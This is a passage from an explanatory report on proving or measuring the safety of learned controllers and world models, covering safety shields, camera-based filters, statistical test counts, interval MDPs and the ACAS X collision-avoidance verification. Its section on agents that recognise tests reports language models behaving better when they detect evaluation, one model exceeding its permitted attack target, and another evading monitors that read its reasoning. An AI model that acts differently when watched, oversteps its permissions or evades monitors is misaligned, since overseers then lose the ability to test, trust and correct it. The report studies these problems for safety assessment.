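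*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, by the same researchers, replaces the single model with a set of candidate models. To build the set, engineers use verification-preserving model updates, which change a model's equations, its controller and its safety proof together. For example, one update turns a stationary obstacle into one that moves in a circle, and makes the controller keep clear of the whole circle. At run time, the agent takes only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate, and discards any candidate that an observation contradicts. If one candidate is accurate, the agent stays safe, because it never discards that candidate and takes only actions that are safe under it. In a cruise-control task with an unknown error in the acceleration, this method had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, while Justified Speculative Control had 204.

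For the warehouse cart, the candidates might be a dry floor, where it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and a wet floor, where it brakes at only 1. At 2 metres per second, the cart would have to allow 2 metres for stopping instead of 1 until a brake test ruled out the wet floor. If the cart then reached a wet patch, the theorem would no longer apply, because neither candidate describes a floor that is dry in one place and wet in another. Adding such a candidate makes the agent more cautious, and with enough candidates there may be no action that is safe under all of them.

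### Learning the guard's model from data

Engineers had to supply at least the form of the equations in these examples. VELM, which Wang and Zhu (2024) present in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*, learns them during training:

1. The agent explores with a random, unguarded policy and records what happens.
2. A symbolic regression program searches for formulas, built from arithmetic, sines and cosines, that predict the next state.
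3. VELM widens each prediction by the largest error in the recorded data.
4. The agent trains a neural policy inside this model.
5. VELM fits a simpler controller that imitates the neural policy, with a separate linear formula for each time step, and proves it safe in the model by closed-loop reachability.
6. The agent explores again. The shield accepts the neural policy's action if every next state that the model allows lies in the region covered by the proof. Otherwise the linear controller acts.

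VELM then repeats steps 2 to 6 with the new data, but refits the formulas only when an observation falls outside the predicted range. Formulas suit this purpose better than a neural world model because the enclosures in a reachability proof grow more slowly with formulas.

On ten control tasks, VELM had 99.7% fewer unsafe steps during training than SPICE, an earlier method that linearises a neural world model and looks about five steps ahead. It also had fewer unsafe steps on every task than a method that penalises expected violations but doesn't block actions. Almost all of VELM's violations came from the first policy, which has no shield because there is no model yet, so in a warehouse those first trials would need an empty floor.

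Violations can also occur later if the model is wrong. Suppose that, for every state and action, the real next state has at most a δ chance of falling outside the predicted range. Wang and Zhu prove that the agent is then safe after t steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. Guaranteeing a 99% probability of safety after 1,000 steps requires a δ of about one in 100,000. VELM doesn't establish δ. It uses the largest error seen so far and assumes that the data were sufficient, an assumption that is least certain in states the agent has rarely visited.

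### Filters that work from camera images

It is hard to write a formula for sweets spilling out of an open bag, so Nakamura and colleagues compute the doomed states inside a world model learned from video. A classifier trained on labelled images serves as ℓ and identifies latent states in which a spill has happened. A second network learns V by reinforcement learning on runs simulated in the world model, and a third learns the safest action in each latent state. At run time, this latent safety filter predicts the result of a proposed action and substitutes the safest action if V is too low.

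The guard now consists of several unverified neural networks, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation lacks formal assurances. They tested it on a simulated car that has to avoid a round obstacle. The image-based safety policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of the 250 starts where an exact solution guarantees safety, compared with 246 for a learned policy that knew the car's true position.

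Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, found that a world model can also wrongly predict an escape from a hazard. When they simulated a car driving into a hazard that was missing from the training data, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. Their filter uses several networks trained to predict the next latent state and counts a situation as a failure when their predictions differ widely, so it steers the robot away from unfamiliar situations as well as known hazards. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a failure, such as a spill or a toppled block.

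| Task | Runs per method | No filter | Nakamura and colleagues | Seo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block from between two others (simulated) | 50 | 36% | 20% | not tested |
| Lift an open bag of sweets (real robot, poorly trained policy) | 15 | 73% | 27% | not tested |
| Pull the middle block from a stack of three (simulated) | 1,000 | 41% | 30% | 20% |

These reductions are useful, but one run in five still fails with the filter, which is far from provable safety. Seo and colleagues do have a statistical guarantee for the disagreement threshold, but it limits only how often the filter mistakes a familiar situation for an unfamiliar one, not how often it misses a danger.

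Networks trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong answer. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car that moved 1.5 times as fast in a slippery zone as it had in training. The networks' disagreement stayed low, and the earlier filters let the car hit an obstacle. Cao and Bansal's filter compares each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next image. It then considers a range of latent states around its next prediction, which widens as recent errors grow, and judges the action by the worst of them. In the slippery zone, it intervened early enough to steer the car clear. Their theorem bounds the share of steps on which the model's error exceeds this range. A 5% bound would still allow 50 such steps in a 1,000-step shift, and one may be enough to cause a collision.

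### What a guard depends on

A guard with a flawless proof still needs a correct description of the hazard. The shield for the dock, for example, does not protect workers. A learned filter also needs examples, because it can protect only against outcomes that its world model can predict. Nakamura and colleagues recorded 150 demonstrations that spilled sweets, which is harmless, but nobody could gather examples of injured workers that way. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify the hazard with an image at run time, which makes it easier to change, but the world model still has to predict how the robot would reach that hazard.

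The filter's sensors must reveal the hazard in time. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. With an infrared camera as well as an ordinary one, the filter lifted the pan before the wax overheated in all 20 trials. With the ordinary camera alone, it failed in 85% of trials. In another task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that held rice. The camera could see a spill once it had happened, but couldn't show beforehand whether the bottle was full. The camera-only model estimated less than a 20% chance of a spill for over half of the movements that caused one. Using the extra sensors during training improved safety even when the robot later had only a camera, though it also made the robot more cautious.

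An encoder can also discard information that is visible in the camera image. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) trained a world model on images of a ball in a maze with a movable block. They built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one and hazardous in the other. A filter that used the world model's latent state gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair. No later component can correct this, because it receives practically the same input for both scenes.

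The guard also needs a safe backup policy. Mootz and colleagues call a state recoverable if the backup policy, starting from that state, avoids every failure and reaches a set of safe states that it never leaves. Braking works for the ball because the ball stays put once it stops. It works for the cart only if nothing can run into a stationary cart, and it wouldn't work for an aircraft in flight.

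Finally, the fallback needs time to work. Nakamura and colleagues' filter checked the robot 15 times a second. At that rate, a cart moving at 2 metres per second covers 13 centimetres between checks, which the guard has to add to the stopping distance. With one bag of M&M's, which was stiffer than the Skittles bags in the training data, the filter began to intervene before the sweets fell out but too late to prevent the spill.

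### The price of caution

A guard that refuses too much can make an agent useless, as the cruise-control car showed. Mootz and colleagues measured this cost by setting three filters to accept about 2% of hazardous actions:

| Filter | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 72% | 48% |
| Uses the world model's latent state | 30% | 39% | 4% |
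| Uses a world model also trained on safety labels | 32% | 32% | 1% |
| Uses a separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 16% | 72% | 7% |

A filter that can't tell where the block is has to refuse many harmless pushes to stay within its 2% limit, which explains much of the lost performance in the middle two rows. The limit is an average over all hazards, and the filter in the second row accepted 15% of the hazards that the block caused. Mootz and colleagues set the limit using random actions, so it may not hold for a planner, which could more often propose hazardous actions that the filter accepts.

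Better models also let shields interfere less in other systems. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, VELM's shield overrode 12% of actions, compared with 81% for SPICE, whose approximations are cruder. VELM earned about as much reward as an unguarded learner on nine of its ten tasks. Wang and Zhu's bound on the reward lost during training includes a term proportional to how often the shield intervenes, so that term shrinks if the policy learns to avoid being overridden. A guard may even help the agent learn. Fulton and Platzer's guarded learner followed the leading car properly from 473 starts, compared with 72 for the unguarded one. A policy that is already careful loses little by being guarded. A well-trained policy for lifting the bag of sweets spilled one sweet in 15 runs, both with and without Nakamura and colleagues' filter.

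These safeguards still reduce performance in some tasks. In VELM's tenth task, a model of a molecular network that starts close to the unsafe region, the shield overrode 49% of actions and the agent earned less reward than the unguarded learner. In the block-pulling task, Seo and colleagues' filter left 8% of runs unfinished, compared with 1% for the earlier filter. A version with a cruder measure of uncertainty cut failures further, from 20% to 18%, but left 28% of runs unfinished. That is a poor trade for a robot that handles toy blocks, but a warehouse manager might accept it for a cart that works among people.

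## What can be guaranteed from test runs and sampled data?

The evidence for the camera-based safety filters came from counting failures. In the hotplate experiment by Kim and colleagues, for example, the filter with the infrared camera lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials. Counting doesn't require equations, a world model or access to the policy's weights, so it works for a policy of any size, as long as the policy stays fixed. But 20 successes provide only a weak guarantee.

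### The rule of three

Suppose a policy fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

A policy that fails with probability 3/n on each run has about a 5% chance (e⁻³) of completing n independent runs without a failure, and a policy with a higher failure rate has a smaller chance. After n runs without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

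For the hotplate, the rule gives a limit of 15% (the exact figure is 14%). For the cart, a thousand collision-free shifts would give a limit of 0.3% on the collision risk per shift, and a limit of one in a million would take three million. A company that runs 100 carts for one shift a day would need 82 years to collect them. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more runs. A single failure raises the 95% limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the company would need about 4.7 million shifts in total to reach the same one-in-a-million limit.

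### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars, treating each mile as a run. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The table shows how many miles an autonomous fleet would have to drive to support each of three claims with 95% confidence.

| Claim about the fleet | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
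|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than the human rate, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Failure rate known to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Better than the human rate, if truly 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row also requires an 80% chance that the test detects the improvement. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't use test-driving alone to show, before release, that their cars cause few enough deaths.

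Ten years later, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. That is almost 275 million, but Waymo says it is still too few for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths combined, it reports 95% fewer than average human drivers would have had on the same streets, or about 3 instead of 58. Even allowing for chance, 3 observed crashes are consistent with an expected number of at most about 8, well below 58. This result needed far fewer miles than the billions in the table because serious injuries are more common than deaths and the difference from human drivers is much larger than 20%.

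Waymo collected these miles by putting the cars into service, so the data couldn't have justified that decision. The company says it relies on a separate safety case for that, which it reviews before each release.

### Statistical model checking

Collisions are easy to recognise, but a specification may be more complicated, such as "whenever the battery falls below 20%, the cart reaches a charger within 200 steps". In statistical model checking, a program tests each sampled run against a specification written in formal logic, then uses the share of successful runs to estimate the probability of success. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate is within ε of the true probability, with confidence 1 − δ, after

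n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent runs. At 95% confidence, that is about 18,000 runs for an accuracy of 1 percentage point and 1.8 million for 0.1 points. The runs have to be long enough to settle the question, so a rule such as "the cart eventually returns to its bay" needs a deadline.

If engineers only need a decision, they can stop testing as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose they want to decide whether the collision risk per shift is 1% or 2%, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. A fixed-size test needs about 1,550 shifts. A sequential test, which updates the relative likelihood of the two answers after each shift, needs about 850 on average if the risk is 1% and 680 if it is 2%.

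The resulting guarantee applies to the average risk over the mix of conditions that produced the runs. If one shift in 30 is a night shift, a policy that collides on 30% of night shifts and never by day has an average collision risk of 1% per shift. Engineers who want a guarantee for night shifts have to sample them separately.

Tests are easier to run in a simulator, but the results hold only for the simulator. Engineers can also use a simulator to make rare failures common, a technique called importance sampling. Suppose the cart crashes only if three independent faults occur in the same shift, each with a probability of 1%. The true risk is one in a million. If the engineers raise each fault's probability to 50%, one simulated shift in eight ends in a crash. They then weight each crash by (0.01/0.5)³, or 0.000008, to correct for the change. A thousand simulated shifts estimate the risk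 with a standard error of only about 8%. But the correction assumes that the 1% probability is right. If each fault's probability is actually 2%, the risk is eight times higher, and no number of simulated shifts would reveal this.

### Conformal prediction

Engineers may want a margin of error for a prediction instead of a failure rate. Suppose they have recorded 99 shifts and noted, for each one, the largest distance between the cart's actual position and the position its world model predicted. The 95th smallest of these 99 errors is 40 centimetres. If the next shift comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when it is ranked with them. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being 40 centimetres or less.

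This method is called conformal prediction. For a failure chance of α, the margin is the recorded error at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The method works for any model, because a bad model gets a wide margin. The runs must be exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, but they don't have to be independent.

The 95% is an average over both the next shift and the recorded data. If 5% of shifts use a rarely visited shortcut, the margin can fail on all of them and the guarantee still holds. With 99 recorded shifts, about one set of recordings in 20 would produce a margin that covers less than 91% of later shifts. A margin that fails at most once in a million shifts needs at least 999,999 recorded shifts. The rule of three requires about three times as many for the same limit, but only because it gives 95% confidence instead of averaging over the recorded data.

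Conformal prediction can also be used on networks that are too large for an exact verifier. Kaulen and colleagues describe a verification tool, NNV, that uses it because it scales better to large networks and inputs, although the resulting guarantee is only probabilistic.

Using the margin can invalidate it. If a guard starts keeping the cart 40 centimetres further from the shelves, the cart drives differently, so the recorded shifts no longer represent how it drives. The engineers would have to record new shifts with the guard switched on.

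### Interval MDPs

Test runs cover one policy under one mix of conditions, so engineers have to repeat them if either changes. Engineers can instead use the data to build a model that represents the uncertainty in its estimates. An interval MDP gives each transition a range of possible probabilities instead of a single number, and a verifier then searches for the worst case within those ranges. This is the most direct way to get a proof from data. Interval MDPs belong to a broader class called robust MDPs, in which the set of possible probabilities can have any shape.

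Suppose the cart slipped on 8% of 18,000 crossings of wet patches, and 10% of 18,000 recorded slips ended with the cart hitting a shelf. Hoeffding's inequality gives each figure a margin of 1 percentage point, so the intervals are 7% to 9% and 9% to 11%. In the worst case, each crossing has a 0.09 × 0.11 = 0.99% chance of a collision. If the cart makes 20 crossings in a shift, its collision risk is at most 18%, compared with an estimate of 15%.

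A larger model needs a systematic search, so the verifier works backwards from the end of the shift. In each state, it moves as much probability as the intervals allow towards the next states with the highest risk, while keeping the total at 1. If every interval contains the true probability, the result is an upper limit on the real risk. The verifier can repeat the calculation for a new policy without new data, as long as the intervals cover the actions the policy takes.

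All the intervals have to be right at once. The cart alone has 8,000 states and 4 actions, or 32,000 state-action pairs. If each pair has one uncertain probability with a 95% interval, about 1,600 intervals will probably be wrong. To be 95% confident in all of them, the engineers have to divide the 5% chance of error among the pairs, which raises the requirement from 18,000 samples per pair to about 70,000, or 2.2 billion in total. Collecting them would take 37 minutes in a simulator that produces a million samples per second and 71 years on a real cart that tries one action per second.

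The intervals also have to be narrow, because an extra 0.1% chance of a collision per step adds up to a 63% risk over a shift. With Hoeffding's inequality, reaching even that precision takes about 1.8 million samples per pair, before any allowance for the number of intervals. But the inequality requires more samples than necessary for rare events. If a transition never occurs in 18,000 tries, the rule of three bounds its probability at about 0.017% with 95% confidence. Engineers can also rule out physically impossible transitions without any data. For example, a cart in the middle of an aisle can't reach the loading dock in one step, so that transition has zero probability.

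Known physics has also helped researchers build large models. In *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (2023), Thom Badings and colleagues worked with interval MDPs of up to hundreds of millions of transitions. They assumed that the equations of motion are known and that only the random disturbance, such as wind, has to be sampled. The disturbance follows the same distribution in every state, so one set of samples is enough for the whole model. A model of the cart and one worker would be about the same size, with 16 million states, 4 actions per state and a few outcomes per action. With three workers, the model would have 64 trillion states, making it far larger than those in the paper.

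Worst-case analysis can be too pessimistic because it usually chooses each state's probabilities separately. For example, a damp day makes the whole floor slippery, but the intervals also allow a floor that is slippery only where slipping is most dangerous. Like any method based on counting, interval MDPs can't work directly on camera images. Marzari and colleagues list rare failures over long runs and guarantees over sets of possible environments among the open problems.

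### When deployment differs from the tests

All these methods assume that later runs resemble the sampled ones, and even a small mismatch can undermine a strict claim. Suppose the cart has completed three million shifts without a collision, but one later shift in 1,000 involves conditions that the tests never included, such as a power cut. The tests put no limit on the risk during those shifts, so the overall limit is about one in 1,000 instead of one in a million.

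Crash rates depend heavily on driving conditions. Waymo estimates that the human rate of serious crashes is about four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so it adjusts its comparison for where its cars drive. The comparison excludes motorways, and Waymo's cities have no appreciable snow, so the results don't cover either. The cars can also do worse in one city even when their average is good. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes an independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four cities, but a higher rate in Austin. Waymo's own figures, which run to June 2026, show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. The two results cover different periods and kinds of crash,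 so they don't necessarily conflict.

Retraining creates another mismatch, because the tests were run on the old policy. Waymo pools miles from many software versions, since splitting them would leave too little data on each. The resulting crash rate is therefore an average over past versions and doesn't bound the rate of the newest one.

A team that retrains until a version passes also can't claim 95% confidence if it reports only the final test. Suppose it tests 20 versions in turn, each with a true failure rate of 3/n. Each has a 5% chance of getting through n runs without a failure, so there is a 64% chance that at least one does. The team can correct for this by planning for 20 attempts and dividing the 5% among them, which doubles the number of clean runs each version needs.

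### Agents that recognise tests

An agent can also create the mismatch itself by behaving differently when it recognises a test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes evidence from September 2025 that this Anthropic language model did so. In one set of tests, the model showed awareness of being tested about 13% of the time, and generally behaved unusually well afterwards. When researchers suppressed internal features associated with recognising fake or suspicious situations, misaligned behaviour became more common in some cases. Even then, the model was at least as well aligned as its predecessors, so recognising tests explained only part of its improvement.

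The problem is more serious for newer models. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, never did. The rule of three would give an upper limit on Astra's failure rate from that result, but only if Astra behaves the same way outside tests. According to Transformer, the independent evaluator Apollo Research found so much test awareness in Astra that it didn't count low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests as substantial evidence either way. A revision to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

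Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, seems to recognise tests even more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that it showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. This doesn't show that the model behaves worse in real use, but it makes good test results weaker evidence.

A simple calculation shows by how much. Suppose an agent recognises a share r of its tests and always behaves well in those, while in the rest it behaves as it would in deployment. Only n(1 − r) of the n tests are then informative, and the rule of three becomes

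failure rate ≤ 3 / (n(1 − r))

With 3,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.1% if the agent recognises none of them and 1% if it recognises 90%. If it recognises all of them, there is no limit, however many tests it passes. Nobody knows r, the fraction of tests the agent recognises, because an agent can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Evaluators can make tests harder to tell apart from real work, for example by basing them on recorded tasks. They can also count failures in deployment, as Waymo does, which removes the difference between test and use, but the failures then have real consequences. Counting requires someone to notice each failure. A crash is hard to miss, but a language-model agent may hide what it has done. The November system card reports that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

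## How do human-engineered world models compare with learned ones?

A guarantee from test runs covers only conditions like those of the tests. To prove something about other conditions, engineers need a model of the environment, which they can write themselves or train from data. Aircraft collision avoidance is a well-documented example of a model written by engineers. They described encounters between two aircraft as an MDP, computed the best policy for it, and later compressed one version of that policy into neural networks. Researchers have looked for errors at each stage.

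### Two aircraft as an MDP

Large passenger aircraft carry a system called TCAS, which advises the pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. The US Federal Aviation Administration led the development of ACAS X, the successor to TCAS. The engineers of ACAS X built a Markov decision process (MDP) that contains estimated probabilities that each aircraft will climb, descend or turn. The MDP puts a large penalty on a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and a small penalty on each advisory, because needless advisories disrupt the pilot's work.

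Dynamic programming turns this model into tables of scores for 648,591,384,375 combinations of positions, speeds and earlier advisories. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between the nearest entries and picks the best-scoring advisory, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". According to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), the aviation standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018 as the standard to replace TCAS.

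A policy can be optimal for this MDP and still cause a collision, because the MDP trades off collisions against needless advisories and replaces continuous positions with a grid.

### When is the advice safe?

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, checked the tables against a second engineered model, a hybrid program of the aircraft's motion. For each advisory, they worked out a safe region, the set of relative positions and speeds from which the advisory prevents a near collision if the pilot follows it.

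Suppose two aircraft fly level towards each other at the same altitude, and one pilot is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at a minimum of a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. At that minimum, the aircraft reaches its climb rate after 3.1 seconds, when it has gained 39 feet, and reaches a gain of 100 feet 2.4 seconds later. The advisory is therefore safe if the aircraft are at least 6 seconds away from being within 500 feet horizontally. If the pilot flies level for 5 seconds before responding, 11 seconds are enough. The full proof also covers pilots who accelerate up or down during the delay.

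Jeannin and colleagues used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove that, however many advisories ACAS X issues, no near collision happens in the model as long as the aircraft are always in the safe region of the current advisory. The theorem represents speeds, delays and accelerations as symbols, so engineers can reuse it when the tables change.

The team then compared the safe regions with every entry in the tables. For a pilot who responds after 3 seconds, 97.7% of the entries were either safe or unresolvable (no available advisory was provably safe). In the other 2.3%, about 15 billion entries, the tables recommended an advisory that wasn't provably safe even though another one was.

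Many of these counterexamples were harmless, because ACAS X can issue a new advisory every second and correct the first. A longer study by Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, therefore also accepts an advisory if a later one can still prevent a near collision. Between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples remained, or at most 0.14% of the entries, depending on the pilot's assumed delay and acceleration. The comparison took about eight days on 480 processor cores. Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test but not a verification, because it doesn't cover the states between grid points, where ACAS X interpolates.

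Both studies assume that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) extends the proofs to cases where the other aircraft manoeuvres.

### An error in the engineers' model

One counterexample exposed a mistake in the ACAS X tables. An aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards an intruder that is 4,000 feet ahead, 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. If the pilot kept climbing, the aircraft would pass about 1,000 feet above the intruder. ACAS X advises the pilot not to climb. The aircraft levels off, and about 20 seconds later the two pass within 67 feet of each other vertically. The developers inspected the tables, found that a major cause was an inaccurate estimate of the horizontal timing, and began to improve that estimate.

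A disagreement between two engineered models revealed the mistake. But two models can share a mistake, so engineers still need measurements. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting advice. A proof that assumes pilots follow every TCAS advisory doesn't apply when they don't, and only data about real pilots can show how often that happens.

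### From tables to neural networks

ACAS Xu, a version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, advises turns instead of climbs and descents. Its table was so large that engineers trained 45 neural networks to imitate it, which together are about 1,000 times smaller. These are the collision-avoidance networks from the step-wise competitions, in which verifiers proved most of the properties. A typical property is that the network commands a turn if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

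None of these proofs shows that the aircraft avoid each other. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tested this by working backwards from collisions:

1. Divide all the collision states into small pieces, 1.27 million in their first attempt.
2. For each piece, compute the states from which the aircraft could have reached it one second earlier.
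3. Round those states to a grid, run the network on each, and discard the ones where it would have commanded a different turn.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no states are left, or until the aircraft are so far apart that the encounter hasn't begun.

If no states are left for any piece, the version that rounds its inputs is safe. If the search reaches the start of an encounter, the researchers replay that encounter with the original networks. The method only has to run the networks, so their size hardly matters. However, it only works on problems with few state variables.

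The search found collisions within a minute, and they also occurred with the original networks. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turned it back into that path. In another, the relative angle jumped from −180 to 180 degrees a few seconds before the collision, and the command switched from a weak left turn to a strong right one. Bak and Tran suspect that the jump was the cause. They did prove the rounded version safe for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which took 3.7 million cases and 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, they found another collision when using the original networks.

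Random testing could easily have missed some of these cases. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters contained 17 collisions on average. When their altitudes were converging, finding one collision took about 21 million encounters. Bak and Tran analysed the networks, not the original table, so their result doesn't show whether the compression introduced the errors.

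Each result depends on its own assumptions:

| Result | Response to advice | Other aircraft | Sensors | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe regions for ACAS X (2015, 2016) | Starts within a set delay, with at least a set acceleration | Straight line, constant speed | Perfect | Turns by either aircraft |
| Comparison with the ACAS X tables | Delay of 0 to 5 seconds | Straight line, constant speed | Perfect | States between grid points |
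| Single-decision proofs for ACAS Xu | No assumption | No assumption | Readings within a stated range | Everything after the decision |
| Bak and Tran on ACAS Xu | Immediate and exact | Straight line, constant speed | Perfect | Moments between checks, one second apart |
| Small vertical system in the 2026 competition for neural controllers | Middle or worst permitted acceleration | Constant horizontal course | Perfect | Anything after 10 seconds |

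The last row is the collision-avoidance benchmark that Sasaki and colleagues describe.

Assuming perfect sensors and a pilot who immediately turns as instructed makes safety easier to prove, so the proof may not carry over to real flights. The same assumptions make a counterexample stronger, because if the networks still cause collisions, engineers can't blame sensor noise or slow pilots.

### Learned models when conditions change

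The ACAS Xu networks are learned policies, so they don't show how a learned world model performs under new conditions. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) tested this in *stable-worldmodel* using Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. They trained several world models on camera images of expert runs, and a planner then used each model to choose actions. The table gives the share of goals the planner reached with three of the models.

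| Test | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts and goals from expert runs | 94% | 78% | 92% |
| Starts and goals from random runs | 51% | 51% | 20% |
| Random runs, new background colour | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Random runs, new colour for the agent | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Random runs, new size for the agent | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Random runs, new shape for the agent | 26% | 52% | 18% |
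| Random runs, new shape for the block | 12% | 14% | 8% |

The results for changes in colour, size and shape are best compared with the second row. Relative to that row, most of these changes cut the success rates of LeWorldModel and PLDM by more than half. A new background colour doesn't affect how the block moves, yet it reduced LeWorldModel's success rate from 51% to 6%. LeWorldModel succeeded more often with green backgrounds, probably because the target in the training images was green.

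An engineered model that predicts the block's motion from its position and angle would be unaffected by colour. But another component, often a neural network too, has to find the block in the image first. A fair test would change the colours for the whole system, including that component. ACAS X largely avoids this problem because it receives positions and speeds from sensors and from other aircraft, not from camera images.

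Prediction error was a poor guide to which plans would work. Maes and colleagues compared successful and failed plans in four settings that differed increasingly from the training data, with 256 runs in each. The errors rose from one setting to the next, but within each setting the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped, so engineers couldn't have used an error threshold to decide which plans to trust.

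Better training can reduce this sensitivity. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) trains an encoder to ignore visual differences that don't affect behaviour, using the bisimulation idea behind DeepMDP. On Push-T with only 1,000 training samples, five visual changes lowered its average success rate from 36% to about 33% (a relative drop of 7.8%), while DINO-WM's fell from 48% to about 25% (a relative drop of 47.6%). The method makes the model more robust to the changes tested, but it gives no guarantee for others.

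### Can a learned model recover the true variables?

A safety rule for the cart refers to its position and speed, while a learned model uses latent variables that may have no physical meaning. A learned model is identifiable if its training objective determines the true variables, up to a known ambiguity such as a rotation. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves an identifiability result for LeJEPA, a method that trains an encoder without reconstructing images.

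LeJEPA has two objectives. Two related views, such as successive video frames, should have similar latent states. Over the whole dataset, the latent states should follow a standard bell curve in every direction, which stops the encoder from giving every image the same latent state. The theorem states that the encoders that meet both objectives perfectly are exactly those whose latent state is a rotation or reflection of the true variables. It makes several assumptions:

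- The true variables are independent of each other, and each changes independently of the rest.
- Each follows a bell curve, which is the same for both views.
- The next value is ρ times the present one plus independent, normally distributed noise, with the same ρ for every variable.
- The encoder has exactly as many outputs as there are true variables.
- Training reaches the best possible value of the objective, with unlimited data.

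The proof splits each output of the encoder into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. From one frame to the next, the linear part keeps a correlation of ρ, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³. If ρ is 0.9, these correlations are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Any nonlinear distortion therefore makes successive latent states less similar, so the best encoder has none. Klindt and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, apart from some standard results they took as axioms. They also proved a converse, that among worlds with independent variables, a stable distribution and additive noise, only those whose variables follow a bell curve have this guarantee.

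A second theorem covers imperfect training. If the loss is δ above its minimum and the outputs' covariances are off by ε, the average squared error is at most

D + (ε + D)², where D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ))

With ε = 0 and δ = 0.01, this bound is about 0.06 for ρ = 0.9 and 0.76 for ρ = 0.99, on a scale where each true variable has a variance of 1. When successive frames are almost identical, even a large distortion barely raises the loss. The engineers can't calculate the bound from the training loss alone, because they also need to know ρ.

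In simulations that met the assumptions, the latent states explained over 99.9% of the variation in up to 2,048 true variables. For a simulated robot arm with two joints, the encoder recovered up to 95% of the variation when the researchers drew the joint angles from a bell curve, but never more than 50% overall when the images came from runs of a trained policy. The joint angles a goal-pursuing policy visits don't follow a bell curve, and neither would the positions of a cart that drives along aisles between shelves.

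Even with a perfect result, engineers would have more work to do before they could verify the cart. *DSReg* (2026), which proposes a way to separate the true variables, points out that each latent variable in LeJEPA can still mix several of them. If the latent space is the floor plan rotated by 45 degrees, neither latent variable is the distance to the shelf. Engineers could work out the rotation from a few images with measured positions. More seriously, the theorem covers only passive observation. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) notes that it doesn't establish how the variables respond to actions, so it doesn't guarantee that the model correctly predicts the effect of braking. The theorem also assumes that the true variables always produce images in the same way, so it doesn't cover a change of background colour.

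### The two kinds side by side

| | Written by engineers | Learned from data |
|---|---|---|
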